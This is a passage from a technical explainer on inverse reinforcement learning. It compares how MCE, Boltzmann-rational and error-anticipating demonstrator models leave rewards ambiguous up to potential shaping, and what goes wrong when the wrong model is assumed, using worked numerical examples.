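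Cao and colleagues confirm the size of the set by counting. The k action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so a policy over n states supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers for the nk expected rewards, and n remain free. In the running example, these are the soft values of S, A and B. (The end of the episode must keep its value of 0.)

They also ran the inversion numerically on a random problem with ten states and five actions, giving the learner the demonstrator's exact policy and the transition probabilities. From six random initial guesses, the learner found rewards whose policies matched the demonstrator's with errors on the order of 0.0001, but the rewards themselves were wrong. More data from this policy would not have helped, because the learner already knew the policy exactly. Adding the policy for a second discount factor did recover the reward up to a constant.

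### The log-policy as a reward

The simplest choice is V = 0 in every state. The last two terms of the formula then vanish, so the reward of each action is (1/β) log π(a|s). In the running example, L gets a reward of −0.595 and R gets −0.802.

A demonstrator with these rewards is myopic, meaning that the future never affects its choices. All its rewards are negative, but in each state the entropy bonus exactly offsets the average reward. At B, for example, the average reward is −0.541 and the bonus is 0.541. Every state is therefore worth 0, and Q_soft equals the immediate reward. The original demonstrator prefers L because A has two good actions and B has only one, while the myopic demonstrator prefers L because its immediate reward is higher. We could not distinguish the two demonstrators using any recording from this environment.

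The future has zero value to this demonstrator, so it behaves the same way with any discount factor γ. The log-policy, used as the reward, therefore explains the recording for every γ, and we can't infer γ from the recording alone. Abbring and Daljord (2020) describe this problem as well known in economics, where researchers usually fix the discount factor in advance.

Cao and colleagues suggest that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, because they make the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This seems too broad. On the map with three equally good routes, the path model gives a probability of two thirds to the stretch that two routes share, but a myopic demonstrator would have no reason to favor that stretch. Cao and colleagues themselves note that the path model agrees with the MCE demonstrator when transitions are deterministic.

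The description fits adversarial inverse reinforcement learning better. This method trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's individual steps from those of a learned policy, and uses the classifier's score to improve that policy. Kang shows that in a deterministic environment, if training succeeds to the point where the classifier can only guess, the score for each step is log π(a|s). The learner has then found the myopic reward, and splitting it into a true reward and a shaping term requires a further argument.

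The log-policy is still useful for comparing policies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that substituting it for the true reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, provided the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Under the log-policy, going right and then taking the better action is worth −0.802 − 0.9 × 0.263 = −1.039, and going left is worth −0.595 − 0.9 × 0.693 = −1.219. The difference is 0.18, just as under the true rewards. Planning ahead with the log-policy therefore correctly shows that going right is better, even though going left has the higher immediate reward under the log-policy.

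However, a learner that considers only log-policies as rewards gains nothing over imitation. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, with this restriction, a standard form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, even on a finite set of demonstrations.

### Random tastes in place of an entropy bonus

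In Rust's economic model of dynamic discrete choice, the demonstrator takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a) and places no value on randomness. Here ε(a) is the action's hidden payoff, often called a taste shock. The shocks are independent across actions and over time, and have a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale 1/β.

The Gumbel distribution is convenient because the best of several Gumbel-distributed payoffs is itself Gumbel-distributed. With β = 1, a payoff with location ν falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − ν))). The best payoff falls below x only if all of them do, so we multiply these probabilities:

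Π exp(−exp(−(x − ν_i))) = exp(−exp(−(x − log Σ exp(ν_i))))

The result is a Gumbel distribution with location log Σ exp(ν_i). Since the shocks have mean zero, the expected best payoff is log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), which is the soft value. Kang uses this to prove that the two models have the same Q-function and policy, and assign the same probability to every recording.

At A, both actions are worth 1, but the demonstrator gets 1.693 on average because it takes whichever has the larger shock. At B, it takes the worse action only when that action's shock is at least 1.2 higher than the other's. When the demonstrator chooses an action, that action's shock averages −log π(a|s), which at B is 1.463 for the worse action and 0.263 for the better one. The average total payoff at B is therefore 1.463 whichever action it chooses.

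The hidden payoff at B, averaged over both actions, is 0.541, which is the entropy of the policy there. The bonus for randomness in the machine-learning account is, in the economic account, the average taste shock of the chosen action. Rawat and Rust split the Q-function into one part from rewards and another from shocks. The soft value at S splits into 0.869 from rewards and 1.250 from shocks. Any estimate of the demonstrator's welfare depends heavily on whether it really enjoys the part from shocks.

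The assumptions that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent over time are strong. Independence excludes someone who is fond of L for weeks at a time, because that person's shocks persist. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive and say they are made to keep computation manageable. Normally distributed shocks, for example, give no closed formula for the choice probabilities.

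They also mention a third reading of the entropy term, by Matějka and McKay (2015). In that model, people choose how much to learn about their options before deciding, and entropy measures the penalty for acquiring that information. Their choices also follow a softmax, but the model covers only a single decision, and extending it to sequences would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

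Economists knew before Cao and colleagues that such choices don't identify rewards. Rawat and Rust credit this finding to Hotz and Miller (1993) and Rust (1994), among others. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out exactly how much remains undetermined in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*. According to Kang, they showed that two payoff functions with the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential that depends on the state. Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for entropy-regularised decision problems almost two decades later.

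### Choosing one reward from the set

Economists usually select a reward by fixing the payoff of one "anchor" action in each state. Van der Laan and colleagues give the example of an outside option, such as buying nothing, whose immediate reward may reasonably be set to zero.

If a₀ is the anchor action and r(s,a₀) is known, the inversion formula for that action becomes an equation for V:

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − (1/β) log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′)]

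The expectation is over the next state after a₀. This equation is the ordinary one for the value of always taking the anchor action, with an adjusted reward, so it has exactly one solution. Putting that V into the inversion formula gives the rewards of all other actions.

Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the idea by fixing the average reward in each state, with the actions weighted by any reference policy. They prove that exactly one feasible reward meets this condition. An anchor is the special case that puts all the weight on one action. Another common rule weights all actions equally and sets their average reward to zero.

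*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) selects the feasible reward with the smallest average squared value, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it. Selecting this "least-squares" reward requires no outside information about payoffs.

The next table applies these rules to the running example. The anchor rule sets the rewards of R, one action at A, and the worse action at B to zero. The least-squares weights are the expected numbers of visits per episode. This adapts the original rule, which is for problems that never end.

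| | True reward | V = 0 | Anchors at 0 | Average 0 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L at S | 0 | −0.595 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
| R at S | 0 | −0.802 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.021 |
| Either action at A | 1 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Better action at B | 1.2 | −0.263 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.259 |
| Worse action at B | 0 | −1.463 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.941 |

All five reward functions lead to the same MCE policy. In all five, the immediate rewards of the actions differ by 1.2 at B and are equal at A, because the episode ends after an action in either state and the value of the next state can't affect the comparison. At S, where the actions lead to different states, the immediate reward of L exceeds that of R by 0 to 0.9, depending on the reward function.

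The anchors are correct at S and B but wrong at A, where the true reward is 1. The error also affects the step before, where the rule gives L a reward of 0.9 to offset the reward lost at A. With an anchor of 1 at A, the rule would have returned the true reward.

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous. Both are right. The assumption excludes no behaviour, since the model can fit any policy that gives every action positive probability, whatever values the anchors have. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the anchors are correct, and if they are wrong, predictions for a changed environment can fail. Evidence for the anchors has to come from something other than the fit, and Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using auxiliary data that records the rewards of actions chosen under the reference policy.

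Belomestny and colleagues say that their rule selects a canonical representative but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Its weights come from the demonstrator's own behaviour, so it may assign different least-squares rewards to two people who have identical rewards but live in different environments.

The rule gives statisticians a definite quantity to estimate. Belomestny and colleagues prove that errors in the estimated policy carry over to the least-squares reward with little amplification. The error can still shrink slowly when the state has many dimensions. With four dimensions and a soft Q-function that is roughly twice differentiable, their bound on the squared error falls approximately as one over the square root of the number of recorded steps, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. They also prove a lower bound with the same rate for rewards whose shaping term is known,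 so most of this difficulty comes from estimating the policy.

Another approach is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Two actions in the same state then have equal rewards, so any difference in their frequency must come from where they lead. In a deterministic problem, the log-odds of choosing one action over the other equal βγ times the soft value of the first action's next state minus that of the second's. Cao and colleagues prove that, in problems that never end, these comparisons determine the reward up to a constant if they link all the states in a chain. The result extends to random outcomes if each state offers enough sufficiently different actions.

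Unlike an anchor, this restriction can conflict with the data, as it does for the two actions at B. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning needs the same restriction to separate reward from shaping. According to Kang, it also needs deterministic transitions, recordings that cover and connect the states, and training that reaches its exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is again ambiguous up to shaping.

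### Continuous states and actions

Theorem 1 applies to finitely many states and actions, but a car's position and speed vary continuously. Belomestny and colleagues prove that the same formula gives every feasible reward when the states are continuous and the actions finite. V can then be any function whose square has a finite average over the states the demonstrator visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results to continuous actions as well.

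With continuous actions, any exact action has probability zero, so a probability density must replace π(a|s) in the formula. The value of a density depends on the scale used to measure the actions, so the inferred reward can depend on it too. Suppose a driver makes a single decision with β = 1 and is equally likely to choose any speed between 50 and 100 km/h. The density per km/h is constant, so on that scale the driver appears indifferent between speeds. The density per unit of log speed is twice as high at 100 km/h as at 50, so on that scale the driver appears to value the higher speed by log 2 = 0.69 more. Potential shaping cannot turn one of these rewards into the other, because it never changes the difference in reward between two actions in a single decision. To infer a reward, the observer must first decide which distribution of speeds would count as having no preference.

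## Demonstrators who do or do not anticipate their own future randomness

The two noisy demonstrators choose differently at S in the running example because they expect different things of themselves later.

With β = 1, both demonstrators take the worse action at B with probability 0.231. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator plans as if it will always take the better action from the next step on, so it values B at 1.2. The MCE demonstrator expects to randomise at B and counts the randomness as a benefit, so it values B at 1.463, although its average reward there is only 0.922.

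A demonstrator could also expect its future mistakes and get no benefit from them. It would value B at 0.922, the average reward it will actually collect. This error-anticipating demonstrator chooses by a softmax over the Q-values of its own noisy policy:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q_π(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_π(s,a′))

The policy π appears on both sides of the equation, so it must be consistent with itself. In the running example, we can compute it backwards from the end of the episode. L is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 and R is worth 0.9 × 0.922 = 0.83, so the demonstrator takes R with probability 0.483.

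| Demonstrator | Value of a state | A | B | Probability of R at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Largest Q-value | 1 | 1.2 | 0.545 |
| Error-anticipating | Average Q-value under its own policy | 1 | 0.922 | 0.483 |
| MCE | That average plus the entropy bonus | 1.693 | 1.463 | 0.448 |

Given how all three behave at B, L brings more reward on average than R. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator favours R only because it overestimates how well it will choose later.

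The MCE demonstrator prefers L most strongly, partly because A offers more entropy. Lowering the reward of both actions at A from 1 to 0.8 separates this motive from that of avoiding mistakes at B. L is then worth 0.72 in reward, while R is worth 0.83 even with the mistakes at B. The error-anticipating demonstrator now prefers R, choosing it with probability 0.527, but the MCE demonstrator still slightly prefers L and chooses R with probability 0.493.

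The names are confusing here too, because Chan and colleagues call the error-anticipating demonstrator in their experiments Boltzmann-rational and describe it as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. Readers can recognise this demonstrator by its value for the next state, which is an average weighted by the softmax probabilities rather than a maximum or a log-sum-exp.

### A train journey with a connection

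Skalse and Abate justify the MCE model with an example of a traveller choosing between two train routes. One is direct. The other has connections and is slightly faster if the traveller catches them all, but slower otherwise. A traveller with limited rationality may prefer the direct train, even though an optimal traveller would take the faster route. They suggest that the entropy term roughly captures this caution.

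Whether it does depends on how many choices each route offers. Suppose the direct train takes 60 minutes. The other route takes 58 minutes if the traveller walks straight to the connecting train and 70 if they stop for coffee and miss it. Each minute has a reward of −0.1, β is 1, and there is no discounting. The gap in reward between walking and stopping is then 1.2, as at B, so the traveller misses the connection 23% of the time and the route takes 60.8 minutes on average.

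A Boltzmann-rational traveller compares 58 minutes with 60 and takes the connecting route with probability 0.550. An error-anticipating traveller compares 60.8 with 60 and takes it with probability 0.481, which is the caution that Skalse and Abate describe. The MCE traveller gets an entropy bonus worth 5.4 minutes at the connection and takes the connecting route with probability 0.614, making it the least cautious of the three.

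If the direct train also offers a choice, even a trivial one between two equally good seats, the MCE traveller gets a larger bonus there, worth 6.9 minutes, and the probability of taking the connecting route falls to 0.443. When routes offer the same number of choices, the MCE traveller therefore favours those where mistakes do little harm, as Skalse and Abate intend. When the number of choices differs, the result can depend on whether the observer lists the choice of seat as an action.

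### Naive and sophisticated agents

Economists have a similar distinction for people whose preferences change over time. A sophisticated agent predicts its own future decisions correctly, while a naive agent assumes that its future self will value the options as it does now. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) credits the distinction to O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) and applies it to preference inference.

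Their agents discount hyperbolically, which can make someone prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route. The route passes a donut shop, and once she is close to it she gives in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is naive about its own noise, while the error-anticipating demonstrator is sophisticated about it. Leaning towards L is a mild version of Beth's detour because it avoids a state where mistakes lose reward. The analogy is imperfect because Alice's future self wants something different, whereas the demonstrator's future self wants the same thing but sometimes fails to choose it.

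A demonstrator can be naive about its future temptations without being naive about its future randomness. All the agents that Evans and colleagues model, including the naive one, choose by a softmax and take their future softmax choices into account. Naive Alice therefore anticipates her random errors but not her temptation. Without discounting, their agent is the error-anticipating demonstrator.

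An observer's assumptions about anticipation can reverse the inferred preference. In one example, an agent ends up at a donut shop twice and at the café once. The model of Evans and colleagues, which allows for both naive and sophisticated agents, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. Using a model without time inconsistency, the observer infers that the agent prefers donuts.

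*Noisy Foresight* reports an experiment in which people had to reason only about their own future actions, and they made substantial mistakes. The model that best explained their behaviour assumes that people expect to make more mistakes when the payoffs of their future actions are closer together. The error-anticipating and MCE demonstrators both have this property. At B, for instance, they expect to take the worse action 23% of the time, but would expect to do so only 8% of the time if the gap in payoffs were twice as large. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator expects to make no mistakes, so the experiment counts against it as a description of how people plan.

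Artificial agents can be naive in this sense too. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) examines models that select each action by conditioning on eventual success. The estimate of success is based on the model's original behaviour, even though later actions will also be conditioned on success. A widely used fix is to fine-tune the model on its own actions.

We can imitate that fix with the earlier demonstrator that expects to choose at random after S and takes L 59% of the time. If it plans again, expecting the softmax behaviour it has just adopted at B, it takes L 52% of the time. Further rounds of planning change nothing, because this is already the error-anticipating policy.

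### Ziebart's objection to choosing action by action

Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2008 to models that apply a softmax to Q* at each junction. On their map, described earlier, such a model favours the separate route over the two that share a first stretch, although all three are equally good. But if those two routes stay apart until the destination, a driver in the model making the return trip chooses among all three at once and takes each a third of the time.

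This happens because routes compete for probability only at the junction where they split. Researchers who work on sequence labelling call this problem label bias. It gives more probability to paths with fewer junctions, and Ziebart and colleagues point out that the best policy may not be the most probable one.

Suppose a driver can take a single road worth 1 or drive to a junction from which two roads are each worth 1.2. With β = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the single road with probability 0.450 and each of the better roads with probability 0.275, so the worst route is the most common.

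Both roads at the junction are equally good, so no choice there can be a mistake, and the error-anticipating driver behaves exactly like the Boltzmann-rational one. The entropy bonus changes the result by raising the value of the junction by log 2, so the MCE driver takes the single road with probability 0.290 and each better road with probability 0.355. The MCE driver also chooses one action at a time, so Ziebart and colleagues' objection really concerns how the model values the next state.

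Treating every path as a separate option can give overlapping routes too much probability. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that on a map like Ziebart's, where two of the three routes overlap, the separate route should have a probability of more than one third. If the overlapping routes differed only in the last few metres, few people would count them as two full alternatives. The paper adds a parameter for each state that can reduce the advantage of overlapping routes.

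This also means that when one of the overlapping routes improves, the other should lose more probability than the separate route does. In the paper's example, as the reward of a state on one overlapping route rises from −4 to 0, the other overlapping route falls from being as probable as the separate route to 0.4 times as probable. In the ordinary MCE model, those two routes stay equally probable. The probability that the shared stretch should get therefore depends on how different the routes seem to the traveller, which none of the three demonstrator models represents.

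### One formula for all three demonstrators

The three demonstrators apply the same softmax to different Q-values, so one calculation can invert all three. We derive this calculation below rather than quoting a theorem.

Suppose a demonstrator values each state by some summary m of the Q-values there, such as the maximum or the average:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = m(Q(s,·))

The only requirement is that if every Q-value in a state rises by c, the summary also rises by c. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

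(1/β) log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − C(s)

where C(s) is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values and is the same for every action. The observer doesn't know C(s), but can apply the summary to both sides. Subtracting C(s) from every Q-value lowers the summary by C(s), so

n(s) = m((1/β) log π(·|s)) = V(s) − C(s)

The observer can compute n(s) from the recorded behaviour. Substituting C(s) = V(s) − n(s) and solving for the reward gives

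r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) − n(s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Only the offset n(s) depends on the type of demonstrator. In the table, H is the entropy of the policy in the state.

| Demonstrator | Summary m | Offset n(s) | Offset at A | Offset at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Maximum | (1/β) log of the largest action probability | −0.693 | −0.263 |
| Error-anticipating | Average under its own policy | −H/β | −0.693 | −0.541 |
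| MCE | Log-sum-exp | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the first two terms of the formula are the optimal advantage, as in the earlier inversion. For the MCE demonstrator, the second term is zero. For the error-anticipating demonstrator, the first two terms are the advantage under its own policy, and this advantage averages to zero in each state.

We can check the formula on the error-anticipating demonstrator at S, where the log probabilities are −0.659 for L and −0.729 for R, the offset is −0.693, and the value of S is 0.866. The formula gives −0.659 + 0.693 + 0.866 − 0.900 = 0 for L and −0.729 + 0.693 + 0.866 − 0.830 = 0 for R, which are the true rewards.

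### Why the partitions coincide

Any choice of V in the formula gives a reward that explains the behaviour. To see this, compute r from π and V, and add γE[V(s′)] to get the Q-values:

Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) − n(s) + V(s)

Their softmax is π because the last two terms are the same for every action. Their summary is n(s) − n(s) + V(s) = V(s), so V is consistent with how the demonstrator values states.

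Suppose two rewards, with state values V₁ and V₂, explain the same policy. The policy determines n(s), so the offset is the same for both and cancels when we subtract the second reward from the first. The difference is V₁(s) − V₂(s) minus γ times the expected value of V₁ − V₂ at the next state, which is potential shaping with Φ = V₂ − V₁. If rewards can depend on the next state, the two can also differ by S′-redistribution. Conversely, shaping changes only V in the formula, so the shaped reward still explains the policy.

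The argument doesn't depend on the details of the summary, so all such demonstrators leave the same ambiguity, including ones who value a state by its worst or median action. But the offset determines which class of rewards the observer infers from a given policy, so an observer who uses the wrong offset can infer the wrong class.

The earlier Lemma C.2 of Skalse and colleagues, which covers a fixed base policy π₀, is the special case where the summary is the average under π₀. The correction in their inversion formula is then −n(s). The error-anticipating demonstrator uses its own policy as π₀, and the lemma does not apply to it directly because that policy changes with the reward. The observer can still compute the offset, since π₀ is the recorded policy.

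The MCE demonstrator does not fit the lemma under any base policy, because with two or more actions the log-sum-exp of a set of values is larger than any average of them. Skalse and colleagues therefore use a separate proof, which shows that potential shaping lowers every soft Q-value in a state by Φ(s), and that a softmax stays the same exactly when all the values in a state shift by the same amount. The requirement on m generalises this step.

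The requirement excludes some demonstrators. Suppose someone in the running example counts only half of the next state's best Q-value. At S they value L at 0.45 and R at 0.54, so they prefer R. Moving the reward from A to L by shaping changes these values to 0.90 and 0.54, so they now prefer L. This person effectively has a discount factor of 0.45, and only shaping with that factor would leave their behaviour unchanged.

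### Several policies for one reward

Unlike the other two, the error-anticipating demonstrator can have self-fulfilling expectations about itself, so one reward function can lead to several policies.

Suppose a state has two actions. Staying has a reward of 0.3 and leads back to the same state, while quitting has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.95 and β = 1, three policies are consistent with themselves:

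| Probability of staying | Q-value of staying | Q-value of quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.722 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.932 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 0.996 | 5.61 | 0 |

A demonstrator who expects to quit by mistake soon sees little value in staying and so quits often, while one who expects to stay sees a large loss in quitting and rarely quits. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has only one possible policy here, staying with probability 0.998, because it values staying at 0.3/(1 − 0.95) = 6 regardless of its own error rate.

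In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) published what they believe is the first decision problem with this property. The problem has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98, and it has two solutions for a range of β. When they ran SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, on it with β = 16.55, the algorithm moved back and forth between the two solutions and never converged.

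This happens because the softmax average can change by more than the values being averaged. With β = 1, an agent choosing between rewards of 2 and 0 gets 1.762 on average. If the better reward rises by 0.1, the average rises by 0.109, because the agent also takes the better action more often. When an action leads back to the same state, this extra gain feeds back into that action's Q-value.

With discounting, the Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators each have exactly one policy, because the Bellman equation that defines each policy has only one solution. The solution is unique because a maximum or a log-sum-exp never rises by more than the largest rise among its inputs, and discounting then shrinks any difference between two candidate solutions.

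Asadi and Littman propose replacing the softmax average with "mellowmax", which is the log-sum-exp minus (log n)/β for a state with n actions and guarantees a single solution. With a fixed β in the softmax, subtracting this term removes the MCE traveller's preference for routes with more choices. Asadi and Littman instead let the sharpness of the softmax vary between states, so that the average Q-value under the policy equals the mellowmax value. Their agent therefore anticipates its own randomness correctly and gets no bonus for it.

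By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the error-anticipating demonstrator always has at least one self-consistent policy. If no state can recur within an episode, as in the running example, there is only one, and we can compute it backwards from the end. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that sophisticated agents with changing preferences also have a self-consistent policy. The proof works backwards when episodes have a bounded length and uses a fixed-point theorem when they do not.

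The definition of ambiguity assumes that a demonstrator model returns exactly one policy for each reward, so it does not fit a model that allows several policies. We can still define the feasible set as all rewards for which the observed policy is self-consistent, and the same formula gives that set.

The feasible sets still divide the rewards into non-overlapping classes. Each set contains every reward that shaping and S′-redistribution can produce from any of its members, so two sets that share a reward are identical. With an optimal demonstrator whose tie-breaking is unknown, by contrast, feasible sets can partially overlap. The three policies in the table have the same feasible set, so an observer learns the same amount about the reward from any of them.

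We can therefore restore the definition by letting the model return the whole set of self-consistent policies, which gives the same partition as for the other two demonstrators. We could instead use a rule that selects one policy for each reward, but the rule itself could reveal information. If it selected the first policy in the table for one reward and the last for a shaped version of the same reward, the observer could tell the two rewards apart. Skalse and colleagues exclude comparable rules for optimal demonstrators.

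Selecting the self-consistent policy with the highest expected return avoids this problem, because shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. But under this rule, a demonstrator in the example above would never stay with probability 0.722, so an observer who saw that behaviour would have an empty feasible set and would have to reject the model.

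## What goes wrong when the learner assumes the other noisy model

When a learner inverts a recorded policy, the offset it subtracts in each state is 0 under the MCE model and (1/β) log max_a π(a|s) under the Boltzmann-rational model. Suppose two learners read the same policy, one with each model, and use the same state values V. Their rewards then satisfy

r_MCE(s,a) = r_Boltzmann(s,a) + (1/β) log max_a′ π(a′|s)

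The last term is the same for every action in a state, so the learners disagree only about how rewarding each state is. The term is close to 0 where the demonstrator nearly always takes the same action, and falls to −(log n)/β where the demonstrator is indifferent between n actions. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore assigns more reward to states with more varied behaviour than a learner that assumes MCE does.

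Lazzati and Metelli derived closed-form centroids that differ in this way. Up to rescaling, the centroid is log π(a|s) for an MCE demonstrator and log π(a|s) − log max_a′ π(a′|s) for a Boltzmann-rational one. They prove that planning with the centroid gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward if the learner assumes the right model.

### Mistaking an entropy bonus for a reward

With β = 1, the MCE demonstrator in the running example takes L 55.2% of the time because A offers more entropy, even though R is better by 0.18. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the most frequent action as the best one, so it concludes that L is better by log(0.552/0.448) = 0.21.

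The table shows one feasible reward for this misreading and one for the opposite misreading, both chosen so that L and R keep their true reward of 0.

| | True reward | MCE demonstrator read as Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator read as MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| L or R at S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either action at A | 1 | 1.693 | 0.307 |
| Better action at B | 1.2 | 1.463 | 0.937 |
| Worse action at B | 0 | 0.263 | −0.263 |
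| Value of R minus value of L | 0.18 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

In the middle column, the best rewards at A and B are the soft values of those states. The demonstrator valued A at 1.693, of which 0.693 was an entropy bonus, but the learner treats the whole amount as reward. An agent that plans with this reward goes left and collects 0.90 instead of 1.08.

The gap at B is still 1.2 in every column because an equal shift to all actions in a state can't affect a choice that ends the episode. The error appears one step earlier, where the actions lead to states with different shifts.

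The error accumulates in longer problems. Suppose a demonstrator chooses once between two rooms and then stays in the chosen room forever, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. In the first room, two actions each have a reward of 0.5. In the second, one action has a reward of 1 and the other −5. An optimal agent would collect a discounted total of 5 in the first room and 10 in the second. The rooms' soft values are 11.9 and 10.0, so the MCE demonstrator chooses the first room 85% of the time. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational infers a reward of 1.19 for each action in the first room, and therefore recommends that room even though it is worth half as much as the second.

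The shift can change the difference in value between two policies with the same starting state by at most γ(log n)/((1 − γ)β), where n is the number of actions in each state. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, this limit is about 6.2, which is large when rewards are around 1.

### Subtracting a bonus that the demonstrator never had

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with the true rewards takes R 54.5% of the time. A learner that assumes the MCE model expects the free choice at A to attract the demonstrator. Since the demonstrator still prefers R, the learner concludes that B is much better than A. It correctly infers that R is the best action, but estimates R's lead as 0.57 when the true lead is 0.18.

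This misreading can also make the worse action look optimal. Let both actions at A have a reward of 1.2, and let the actions at B have rewards of 1.0 and −5. Now L is truly better by 0.18, and the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes it 54.5% of the time. At A the largest action probability is 0.5, so a learner that assumes MCE lowers the rewards there by 0.693, to 0.507. At B the demonstrator takes the better action 99.8% of the time, so the learner lowers its reward only to 0.998. R then appears better by 0.9 × (0.998 − 0.507) = 0.44, even though the demonstrator takes it less often.

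### When the shift does no harm

The shift is harmless if it is itself a potential-shaping term. For this there must be a function U with

(1/β) log max_a′ π(a′|s) = U(s) − γ E[U(s′)]

for every action in every state. Since the left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, all the actions in a state must lead to the same expected U.

One such case is a problem that never ends and has the same largest action probability in every state. If that probability is 0.8, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the shift is −0.22 everywhere and U = −2.2 satisfies the equation. When episodes can end at different times, an equal shift in every state is no longer harmless, because reading an MCE demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational adds the same bonus at every step and makes longer episodes look better than they are.

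In the running example, the condition is that A and B have the same largest action probability. The shift at S doesn't matter, because every episode passes through S once.

If a shift is a shaping term, it is also harmless to an agent that plans with an entropy bonus, as Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues prove in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

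A shift that is not a shaping term may still be too small to change the best action. Lazzati and Metelli computed both centroids for one noisy policy in a 10 × 10 grid world and planned with them in a second grid where the arrow actions were reversed. Both resulting policies resembled one that replays the demonstrator's most common actions. But every square offered the same five actions and the simulations were illustrative, so they provide little evidence about how often the choice of model matters.

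### Which mistakes each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which wrong assumptions about the demonstrator still let the learner infer a good enough reward. These results also appear as Theorems 56 to 59 in their 2024 paper. Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the one that the demonstrator follows. If the true reward is R, the learner sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). They call f robust to g if R′ is always equivalent to R, f can produce every policy that g can, and the learner would infer an equivalent reward if f were the right model.

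R′ and R can be equivalent in a weak sense, meaning they have the same optimal policies, or in a strong sense, meaning they rank all policies in the same order.

Theorem 56 uses the weak meaning. If the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers a reward with the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. This is because the learner always infers a reward whose optimal actions are the demonstrator's most frequent ones.

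The condition can hold even if the exponential formula and the inferred sizes of the gaps are wrong. An MCE demonstrator fails it, however, because it prefers a suboptimal action in some states, such as S. The error-anticipating demonstrator fails it for the same reason, since it takes R only 48.3% of the time.

An epsilon-greedy demonstrator meets the condition if it splits ties evenly. With ε = 0.1, it takes the best action with probability 0.95 at both S and B. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 correctly infers that R and the better action at B are optimal, but it infers a gap of log 19 = 2.94 between the two actions in both states. Under the learned reward, going left loses 2.94, and going right followed by the worse action at B loses 2.65. The true losses are 0.18 and 1.08, so the learned reward ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

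Preserving the whole ranking is much harder. By Theorem 57, the Boltzmann-rational model preserves it only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a different β. Theorem 59 gives the same result for the MCE model and its entropy weight. This is because positive scaling is the only ranking-preserving change that affects a noisy demonstrator's behaviour, and it has the same effect as a change in β.

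If an MCE demonstrator has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner infers rewards twice as large as the true ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats a difference between a person's actual and assumed randomness as a rescaling of their reward.

The theorems let β depend on the reward function, so a demonstrator may be more careful when the stakes are higher overall, but β must be the same in every state. If a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is careful in state S and careless in state B, a learner that assumes a single β still finds the right optimal policy but gets the relative sizes of the gaps between action values wrong.

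Skalse and Abate do not similarly characterise when the MCE model finds the right optimal policies, because they found the condition hard to describe intuitively. Boltzmann-rational demonstrators do not in general meet the condition, as the example with rewards of 1.0 and −5 at B shows. In their 2023 paper, they place the MCE model's robustness somewhere between the other two models'.

By Theorem 58, the optimality model tolerates no misspecification, even under the weak meaning. Any other demonstrator model produces a different set of actions for some reward, and a learner that assumes the observed actions are the optimal ones will then infer the wrong optimal policies. Both noisy demonstrators eventually take every action, so this learner would conclude that all policies are equally good.

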